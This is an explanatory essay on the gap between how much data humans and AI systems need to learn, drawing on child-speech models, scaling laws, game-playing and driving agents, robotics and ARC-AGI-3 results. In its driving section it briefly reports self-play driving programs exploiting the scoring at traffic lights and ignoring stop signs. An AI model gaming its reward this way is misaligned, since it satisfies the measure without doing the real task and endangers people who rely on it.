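Perhaps the speech children hear is unusually good teaching material, and web pages are a poor substitute. Researchers can investigate this with recordings from the BabyView project, in which children wore cameras that recorded their daily lives. Feng and colleagues trained a separate model on the transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, with children between 6 and 36 months old, and repeated every training run five times.

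On a grammar test with a small vocabulary, where guessing gets 50%, models of one standard design trained on a single family's recordings averaged 55%. The model for the family with the most recordings scored 58%, and a model trained on all 20 families' recordings scored 67%. On tests of world knowledge, even the 20-family model did no better than guessing.

The largest family's transcripts came to about 725,000 tokens, less than a month of talk in a household at the upper end of Frank's range, and the transcripts from all the families together came to only about two months' worth. Nobody has yet trained a model on everything that one child heard, so a child's surroundings may still contain enough to learn from.

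In a follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 144 models, nine for each of 16 children, on 100,000-word samples. They tested each model on new speech from every child's surroundings. All the children's models predicted speech from their own household better than speech from other households. But about 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of tested words that were missing from a model's training sample, including names and words for household objects. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words produced nearly the same pattern of similarity between households. Mixing speech from more children improved predictions across households but didn't clearly improve grammar.

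With so little data, the models mostly learn which words a family uses. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from child-directed speech in larger collections either. Small models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from talk with children or from Wikipedia. If something is special about how children get their language, the transcripts don't preserve it in a form these models can use.

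### What the senses add

A transcript leaves out what the child could see and touch while someone was talking, such as the pan in front of a girl who hears "careful, it's hot." Frank lists this sensory experience as one possible explanation of the gap between how many words children and models need, along with social interaction and whatever evolution builds in before birth. If the sensory explanation is right, children don't use less data than models, and counting only words makes them look more efficient than they are.

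Patel estimates that including sensory input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Even 100 billion is only a hundredth of the model's 10 trillion. But the estimate depends heavily on how one converts a scene into tokens, so counting alone can't settle the dispute. Counting every signal in the optic nerves would give a much higher total, though most of those signals repeat what the eye sent a moment earlier.

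Patel's better argument is that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as anyone else, even though sight supplies most of this input. If the quantity of sensory data made people intelligent, blindness would greatly impair intelligence.

Patel cites no studies, and one part of his argument is doubtful. He thinks deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. That may be true of a deaf child whose family doesn't sign, but a child in a signing family can watch conversations much as hearing children listen to them.

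Blind and deaf people also keep their other senses, which may teach much the same things. A child can learn by touch or sight that a cup keeps its shape when she turns it. Ruling this out would require studying people who can neither see nor hear. Helen Keller, whom Turing cited to show that a learner doesn't need eyes, became a writer after learning language through letters her teacher spelled into her hand. However, she could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and afterwards she could still touch, smell and move around. People who are deafblind from birth would be a stricter test, but the cause often affects the brain as well, which makes their development hard to interpret.

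These cases make it unlikely that the volume of sensory data explains the gap. They don't show that a person could become intelligent from words alone, because nobody has grown up that way. Some physical experience may be necessary even if a modest amount is enough.

Training small models on images as well as text hasn't helped much so far. BabyLM has a class for models that learn from both, but no entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 didn't either. The baselines, whose training data included 2.9 million captioned images, scored 54.7 and 55.8 on the language tasks, while a plain GPT-2 trained only on text scored 55.4. This is weak evidence about children, because captioned photographs capture little of the experience of being in a real place such as a kitchen, and the organisers suspect that their own rules limited these models' performance.

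In a third class, a small model could learn by interacting with a larger one that corrected or scored its writing. Charpentier and colleagues found that this generally worked less well than training on text alone.

### Whether bigger models would need less data

Larger networks learn more from the same text, so perhaps today's models learn inefficiently because they are too small. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that the leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, models would have to grow twentyfold to match the brain.

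Patel's answer uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from a 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little data. DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

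Because the two terms are added, making the network bigger shrinks the second term but doesn't change the third. This limits how much data a larger network can save, and the limit can be calculated in three steps.

1. The computation needed for training is proportional to N × D, so 1% more weights costs as much as 1% more data. A developer who spends a fixed budget well will divide it so that each reduces the loss equally. This happens when α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, which makes the size term β/α times as large as the data term.
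2. With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. The developer can then reduce the data from D to a smaller amount D′, until the data term has grown as large as both terms were before: B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With DeepMind's values, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5.

An infinitely large network would therefore need about an eighth of the data to predict text equally well, which Patel rounds to a tenth. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a chart in the paper and refitted the formula. They got values of about 0.35 and 0.37, with which the network would need about a seventh of the data. With DeepMind's values, a 50,000-fold gap shrinks to about 6,000-fold and a 500,000-fold gap to about 59,000-fold.

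The result assumes that the developer split the training budget optimally between network size and data. Developers often train a smaller network on more data because it costs less to run afterwards, and the network's size then accounts for more of the loss. For a network trained on ten times the recommended data, the same formula gives a saving of a factor of about 29, which is still far too little to close the gap.

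Patel also writes that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This holds for both sets of estimates, but not in general. If α and β were both 0.1, the saving would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousandfold. The limit depends on the measured values of α and β, which come from networks much smaller than a brain.

Large networks trained on child-sized data can start to memorise their training examples. When Edman and Fraser made their network four times larger, its average score fell from 48.5 to 36.2 because it overfitted during the final training for particular tasks. A method that adjusts the weights more cautiously raised the larger network's score to 49.3, less than a point above the smaller network's.

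Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve. The derivation supports this for current training methods. A new way of learning would have its own constants, which the formula can't predict.

### Why inefficient learners can still be useful

The gap could slow AI down if developers ran out of text. Epoch AI estimated that the largest public collections, before filtering out junk, were about ten times the size of the largest training sets. If training sets kept growing by a factor of 3.7 a year, they would be as large as those collections in less than two years. Learning the way people do would then be very valuable, because it would get more out of the available text.

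But Patel doesn't think models need human sample efficiency to be useful. He imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would be old before finishing it and could then work on only one project at a time. However, a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Over just one billion sessions, a training set of 100 trillion tokens comes to 100,000 tokens per session, about the length of a novel.

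Common office tasks also suit this approach, because developers can collect or pay for many examples. A model can learn to do accounts even if it needs thousands of times as much practice as a trainee accountant. Patel expects more difficulty with jobs that regularly involve problems unlike any in the training data. He includes software engineering among them, and says he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

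## Faster learners or better prepared ones: games, driving and robots

A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and most people can work out a simple new video game in minutes. Machines have typically needed thousands of times as much practice to do either. People may be quicker because they have a better learning method, or just because they are better prepared. Someone who sits down to a new game already knows that keys open doors and spikes are dangerous.

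The two explanations have different consequences for the argument from childhood. If people learn quickly because of prior knowledge, developers can give a machine such knowledge once and then copy it, as they do with language models. If people learn quickly because they have a better learning method, somebody has to discover that method first, and nobody knows how long that will take.

### Taking the cues out of a game

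*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much players rely on prior knowledge by removing the cues that make it useful. The researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Players got no instructions. The researchers then made versions that removed familiar cues, mostly by changing the graphics but not the underlying game, and recruited 120 new people online for each version.

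| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
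| All of these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Hiding where objects were hurt players' performance more than hiding what they were. With all visual cues removed, players wandered almost at random and many gave up. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

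For comparison, the researchers gave a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program with a built-in "curiosity" that led it to explore. The program needed about 4 million key presses, while people needed about 3,000. Redrawing the game roughly doubled the number of key presses people needed but made little difference to the program, which had no prior expectations about the game. In later versions of the game, the program slowed down only when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its network was designed for cases where they do.

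This experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Removing the visual cues made people 11 times slower, whereas the original gap was about 1,300-fold. At the pace of the small game, the 20 minutes people took without the cues is about 60,000 key presses, still about 65 times fewer than the program needed. People were also playing a larger game that was too hard for the programs of the time.

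Other prior knowledge may explain much of the rest. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues had played an earlier version of their own game hundreds of times, but they had great trouble finishing it when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. The program also learned slowly by later standards.

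### A program that starts with human assumptions

The opposite experiment is to give a machine some of what people know. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did this with a program called EMPA. It doesn't have to interpret a picture, because it receives a list of the objects in the game and their positions. It assumes from the start that objects of one kind behave alike, that some move by themselves and may chase or avoid others, and that objects affect each other only by touching. It then repeats three steps:

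1. It scores possible sets of rules by how well they explain what has happened so far. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets.
2. It looks for kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, and plans how to bring them together.
3. It simulates possible moves under the likeliest rules and picks those that lead towards a win or a useful discovery.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games in the style of Atari, the early home video game console. Everything appeared as plain coloured blocks. They measured how quickly each player learned as follows:

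efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of them. A standard program that learned without such assumptions was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

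This is good evidence that the right assumptions can make a machine learn as fast as a person. But EMPA's assumptions fit these games unusually well. The designers had written the games in a language for describing simple games, and EMPA's hypotheses used a subset of that language, with only fourteen ways for objects to interact. In that respect, EMPA started with more information than the human players. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in worlds that match its assumptions less closely. A busy kitchen is one example, because a machine there isn't given a list of the objects and all the ways they can interact.

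EMPA also needed planned exploration to make use of its knowledge. When the researchers replaced this with largely random moves, EMPA failed badly at games that required several steps in the right order, such as fetching a key to open a door.

### Practising in imagination

A machine without human assumptions can still save on real practice if it learns to predict what a game will do and then practises on its own predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a program that learns Atari games this way:

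1. A neural network condenses the screen into a compact summary.
2. A second network predicts how the summary will change, and what reward will follow, if the program takes a given action.
3. Before each move, the program picks some candidate actions, imagines what would follow from each, and keeps dropping the less promising ones until one is left.
4. It makes that move in the real game. It then trains its predictions on what happened, and its habits on what the search recommended.
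5. It also goes back over old recordings and searches them again with its improved predictions, so it can learn more than once from the same moment of play.

The usual test, Atari 100k, allows a program about two hours of play on each of 26 games. Researchers put the games on a common scale with this formula:

normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a person gets 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human players got the same amount of practice, so the comparison is fair in that respect. That paper's program used a single model for all the games and scored 1.10.

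EfficientZero V2's mean is raised by its scores of 13.8 on Breakout and 12.4 on Demon Attack. Without those two games, its mean would be about 1.5. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games but did very badly on some of the others. In Private Eye, a detective game where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points against a person's 69,571. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored nothing. Random play also scores nothing in Freeway, so a program that explores badly may never find a reward to learn from, whereas a person who sees a chicken and a road has a fair idea of what to do.

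In the essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche uses these results to argue that most of the apparent gap between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons. Knoche thinks machines can learn from little experience if developers use more computation on each piece of it. AI companies have had little reason to do this for language models because more text was usually cheaper.

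Steven Byrnes, whose defence of the lifetime anchor came up earlier, thinks imagined practice should count. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing itself, and Byrnes cites 40 million games of practice. Even if a later program needed only 100 real games and simulated the rest, he would still want to know about the other 39,999,900. A person imagining a game of chess pays little attention to anything else, so imagined practice takes up waking hours too. This seems right if the question is whether machines learn the way people do, but a company with plenty of chips and little data needs to count only the 100 real games.

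Minecraft is a harder test, because each game takes place in a new, practically endless world. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, make tools, use them to make better tools, and dig. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the first program to learn to find diamonds from scratch, without human examples. It needed up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed.

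Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They trained it first to predict the video that would follow from a player's actions, then to imitate the players and recognise when they had completed a task, and finally by reinforcement learning inside its own predicted video. It got most of its understanding from watching, since its predictions were nearly as good with only 100 hours of the recordings labelled with the players' actions as with all of them labelled.

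Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of hour-long games and an iron one in 29%, but it found a diamond in only 0.7%. An experienced player usually finds one within the first half hour. The world Dreamer 4 predicts stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds at a time, so it can't rehearse a plan that depends on remembering where it left something ten minutes earlier.

### Twenty hours of driving lessons

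Driving is the usual example of the gap, because many people learn it and companies have spent heavily on teaching it to machines. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience as training.

That can be checked roughly. At fifteen waking hours a day, 16 years come to about 88,000 hours. Knoche reports that by mid-2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles on public roads by themselves, and that Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion with its supervised driving software. Assuming average speeds of 25 miles an hour for Waymo and 40 for Tesla:

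200 million miles ÷ 25 = 8 million hours, or about 90 times the teenager's 16 years

10 billion miles ÷ 40 = 250 million hours, or about 2,900 times

Patel's ratio therefore fits Tesla's fleet but is too high for Waymo's real driving. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting those would bring its total closer to the ratio. Both totals include a lot of driving by cars that had already learned to drive, and a company doesn't need to train on every uneventful mile. Companies also need a car much safer than a new teenage driver, and learning about rare accidents takes many miles.

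Knoche thinks the size of the car's computer is a large part of the explanation. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many. A smaller network needs more data to reach the same skill.

The Chinchilla scaling law gives this argument some support, because extra size saves more data when the network is far too small. Unlimited size would cut the data needed about 900-fold for a network trained on a thousand times the recommended amount of data, compared with eightfold for one trained on the recommended amount. The law's constants come from text and may be different for driving.

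Simulation can also reduce the need for real driving. In self-play, a program practises in traffic made up of copies of itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave a program about 63 years of simulated driving this way in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Self-play alone can produce drivers that reach their destination but behave strangely around people, because nothing rewards them for driving like humans. So the researchers first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play program for straying too far from that network's behaviour.

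The test used simulated traffic that replayed the recorded movements of real road users. With 30 minutes of human data, the program caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitation program trained on 52 days of driving. But each scene lasts only nine seconds, so at that rate the car would cause a crash about every 21 minutes, far too often for a real road. The replayed cars also can't react to the program's car, and the program receives the positions of nearby cars and road markings directly instead of having to recognise them through a camera.

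Traffic rules are another difficulty. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained programs on a detailed map of a real city. The programs did worse on standard tests than Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. They had learned to exploit the scoring at traffic lights, and they had no incentive to stop at stop signs, a rule that a teenager usually needs to hear only once.

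Self-play gives a machine practice at recovering from bad positions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a driving program, each starting close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained to imitate good drivers drifts off the road. Good drivers rarely get that close to the edge, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover. This is one reason imitation alone needs so much data.

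Some companies say they already need much less data. Helm.ai, which makes driving software, reports in *Factored Embodied AI* that its system trained on simulation and only 1,000 hours of real driving data, then steered through Los Angeles streets it had never trained on. The 1,000 hours are 50 times a teenager's driving lessons but about a ninetieth of the teenager's waking life. However, the claim covers only steering, and a demonstration on chosen routes is weak evidence of how often the system would fail.

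### Robot control

Robots let researchers test a person and a program on the same body. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm or humanoid remotely within hours. If the robot can do useful work with a person at the controls, its hands and motors are good enough, and the problem must be in the software. By his account, developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their programs still can't do complex, open-ended work.

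The person controlling the robot has had years of practice at picking things up. Even so, no robot program has turned millions of hours of demonstrations into the same general skill, and a six-year-old has been awake for only about 30,000 hours. Robots that learn by trial and error also need a lot of practice. Wang and colleagues cite a robot hand that took nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of different shapes using vision.

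The content of the training hours may matter more than their number. A million hours of folding towels on the same table would prepare a robot poorly for work in an unfamiliar kitchen. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the robotics company Physical Intelligence stress that robots need to train on a wide variety of tasks and conditions to cope with new places. They also say that putting robots to work exposes weaknesses that benchmarks miss.

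If robots mainly lack prior knowledge, training on other material should help them, and it does. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on why networks and brains learn so differently, notes that robot programs have benefited greatly from starting with models trained on text and images. Training on robot data has so far done nothing comparable for other tasks. This counts against the view that machines need a body before they can acquire common sense.

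Developers are also trying to let robots practise inside a model's video predictions. Hafner and colleagues trained their video predictor on robot recordings, and people could then steer a robot in the predicted video as it flipped a bowl or moved a towel. Real towels are harder to predict than Minecraft's blocks, and a robot that practises on slightly wrong predictions will learn slightly wrong movements.

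### What fits in a genome

If evolution did much of a child's training in advance, it is unfair to compare a newborn with a randomly initialised network.

Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold the results of so much training. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. His figure is actually generous, because the genome has about 3 billion letters and each is one of only four:

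3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

The human genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, so it can't list the strength of each connection. Most of the genome doesn't describe the brain anyway.

But useful prior knowledge can be compact. EMPA's assumptions about objects would fit on a few pages, and they let it learn some games thousands of times faster than ordinary programs. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, and its genome is about as small as ours. So the genome is too small to store an education's worth of knowledge, but it has room for some well-chosen assumptions and instincts.

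Knoche describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on patterns from simple, randomly chosen grid programs before training it on any language. The network then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. This is a real benefit from material that a short program can generate, but it is tiny compared with a many thousandfold gap.

Patel thinks evolution probably supplied the settings for learning, including the goals the brain learns to pursue. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the brain. An instinct that made babies look at faces, for example, would take little genetic code and lead them to learn a lot about people. Some evidence from games supports this idea. Knoche notes that DeepMind's Agent57, which earned extra reward for reaching new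 situations, beat the human score on all 57 games in the full Atari set, including some with very rare rewards. Developers would still have to find the right signals, and according to Knoche, Byrnes doubts that such signals explain much of the gap.

Research on infants suggests that some preparation comes early and some takes time. According to studies that Dubey and colleagues review, two-month-old babies already expect an object to hold together as it moves. Babies start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but can't tell a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months. Adult players struggled most without the cues that babies pick up earliest. We can't tell from these ages what is inborn and what babies learn quickly, but at least part of the preparation seems to come from experience after birth.

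Patel has a second argument that doesn't depend on the genome. If pretraining on trillions of tokens only gives a model what evolution gave humans, the model should then learn its next skill about as easily as an educated adult does. But developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single problem. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Evolution's head start is a weaker explanation for this difference, because the model has already been pretrained by that stage.

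### Byrnes's challenge

Knoche and Byrnes debated this after Knoche's essay came out in June 2026. Knoche had argued that nobody really learns to drive in 30 hours, because the learner adds those hours to almost two decades of general training. Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's lessons with everything a driving company has collected. He proposed instead comparing a person with a general learning program that gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, including virtual worlds, Minecraft, videos and books, and then 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He said that no known program would then drive as well as a person, and that if one could, somebody would already have used it, because this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

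Knoche conceded that some ideas are still missing, especially about how a program can build a model of the world that lets it learn new things quickly, but he doesn't expect them to look very different from existing methods. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's car computer.

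Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times Byrnes's 30 hours but only a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life. Knoche's machine would therefore need less total experience than the teenager, but all of it would have to be driving. The teenager learns mostly from activities other than driving, such as running, cycling, and watching what other people do. Even if Knoche's estimate is correct, it doesn't meet Byrnes's challenge, which is about turning general experience into a new skill.

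Machines can already do some of this. When Hafner and colleagues trained programs to imitate Minecraft players, a program that started from a general model of text and images did better than one that started from scratch. A program that had first learned to predict Minecraft video did better still, although its training had used far less data and computation.

Knoche also suggested that a network large enough to learn like a person wouldn't fit in a car. That would explain why companies don't sell such a system, but not why nobody has demonstrated one in a data centre, where there is enough memory and the car could be simulated. But companies with a working alternative have little reason to pay for 18 years of general experience to test the idea, so the lack of a demonstration is only moderate evidence that the method doesn't exist.

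Byrnes and Knoche disagree even more about how much computation training would take. Byrnes has guessed that, with the right method, one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, while Knoche thinks it would take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best such card can supply. Knoche also mentions Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who takes the gap as a sign that general AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close it. Byrnes agrees that nobody has the method yet, but if his guess about the graphics card is right, training could require little computation as soon as someone finds it.

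## Learning a new task within one session

Byrnes's challenge was to build a machine that could use broad experience to learn a new skill after a little practice. Language models already do a version of this within a session, through in-context learning.

Language models' ability to learn a new task within one session became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3. Until then, developers usually gave a model extra training for each new task, often with thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a short description and a few examples in its input. It could unscramble words, add three-digit numbers, and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. Larger versions gained more from the examples than smaller ones. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and the ability to learn from examples developed during that training.

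### How attention does it

Most language models are transformers, networks that rely on an operation called attention. The network represents each token as a list of numbers. For each token, attention scores how relevant every earlier token is, then mixes information from the highest-scoring tokens into the current token's list. The network repeats this in each layer, so its prediction of the next token can depend on any example earlier in the input.

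Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, traced this process in a transformer with only two layers. Its input was a row of items, each with a label, followed by one item whose label it had to supply. They compare the task to learning vocabulary from a list such as "chien: dog; chat: cat; poisson: fish; chat: ?". In terms of that list, the network worked like this:

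1. The first layer copies information about each item into its label, so the numbers for "cat" now also carry a trace of "chat".
2. The second layer compares the final "chat" with everything before it. The best match is the label that carries the trace of "chat", so the network answers "cat".

The weights, which determine how the network scores and mixes tokens, do not change when it processes the examples. The link between "chat" and "cat" exists only in temporary numbers that the network computed from this input, so it is lost if the user deletes the examples.

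### What kind of practice teaches a rule

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also tested whether people and transformers learn such tasks under the same conditions. Across several experiments, 530 people saw an image in the middle of a ring of seven images and seven digits, and had to press the right digit. The right digit was always three places clockwise from the matching image in the ring, but nobody told them this. In the main experiment, participants had 150 practice trials with feedback. They could get these trials right either by working out the rule or by memorising which digit belonged to which image.

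One group saw a new image on every trial, while another saw the same image on 139 of the 150 trials. The researchers then tested everyone without feedback, using new images to test the rule and familiar ones to test memory, since the ring no longer contained a match for those. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Practice | Learner | New images | Familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different image every time | People | 86% | 7% |
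| A different image every time | Transformers | nearly 100% | about 10% |
| Mostly the same image | People | 17% | 97% |
| Mostly the same image | Transformers | about 10% | nearly 100% |

Both people and networks learned the rule from varied practice and the answers from repetitive practice. When half the trials were varied and half repetitive, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 networks learned both. People also seemed to follow steps similar to the networks'. When the researchers blurred the screen and let participants uncover small parts of it with the mouse, those who had learned the rule usually uncovered the matching image and then the digit three places on.

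However, only people benefited from a particular order of practice. Those who saw varied images first and repetitive ones second applied the rule better than those who practised in the opposite order, and they remembered the repeated answers just as well. The networks forgot what they had learned in the first half of practice while learning from the second.

Each network trained on 640,000 examples (5,000 steps of 128 examples each), about 4,300 times as many as a person got. But the networks started with random weights, whereas the participants were adults who could already recognise pictures and count to three. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what kind of training produces in-context learning, but a poor measure of whether people or networks learn faster.

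### Ranking five chess players

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, compared learning speed more fairly by using pretrained models. Learners had to work out an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. Before the final test, they saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Presley", and judged each true or false. The final test added reversed statements, such as "Presley is worse at chess than Lincoln", and comparisons between people further apart in the ranking.

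The researchers taught the models in two ways. One was fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the weights. The other was putting the statements and correct answers in the models' input, without changing the weights.

| | People | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of practice needed to pass 90% | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Final test, Einstein ranked above Presley | 90% | 79% | below people |
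| Final test, Presley ranked above Einstein | 86% | 73% | below people |

In-context learning was the fastest, but people were best at drawing conclusions from what they had learned. The fine-tuned models remembered every statement they had practised, yet on statements with the names reversed they did no better than guessing. (The comparison flatters people a little, since it leaves out 18 of the 72 participants, who didn't reach 80% accuracy in practice.)

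People did well partly because many of them reorganised the material. Of the 54 who passed, 37 reported keeping the whole ranking in mind during the test. These people scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. Han and McClelland then put the ranking into the input of Llama 3.1, one of the models, without fine-tuning it on the task, and it answered almost perfectly. The model could use the ranking when it was supplied but hadn't produced one itself, even when the researchers told it to reason before answering.

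The models were from 2024, and the question since then has been whether newer ones organise what they learn without help.

### Games without instructions

The most direct test of learning a new task within one session is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill at any one task is a poor measure of it. By this definition, a program that plays chess very well after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten.

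Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, tested this with puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the new games, reports that the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

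Part of that progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes developers trained their models on huge numbers of them, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the numbering was not in the instructions.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

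ARC Prize tried to make prior knowledge useless in its games, apart from a few basics, such as that objects persist, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues similarly redrew their game's ladders and keys as plain blocks, but ARC Prize also made the rules unfamiliar. It rejected a level if random moves would solve it more than once in 10,000 tries. It also made the private games different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

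### Counting moves

ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. For each level, it compares the model with a human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

ARC Prize gives a level with a baseline of 10 actions as an example:

- 10 actions by the model: (10 ÷ 10)² = 100%
- 20 actions: (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%
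- 100 actions: (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%

Squaring makes the score very sensitive to extra actions. A model that finished every game with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score only 25%. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human baseline, so a model that needs more actions than that to finish a level never finishes it.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. A model gets a little extra credit on levels where it beats the baseline, but no game can score above 100%. The final score is the average over all games.

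People do worse on ARC-AGI-3 than the usual description of the benchmark suggests. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two testers finished each one. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%. A model that scores 100% therefore does far better than the average tester.

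### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that the best verified score was 1.5% by the end of June. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

On 3 September, ARC Prize published two results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model keeps between moves only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, which is software that preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

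ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. That figure must come from the adapter run, because a model that beat the median person that often couldn't score as low as 62.7%.

Newer models have since raised the scores on both setups:

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
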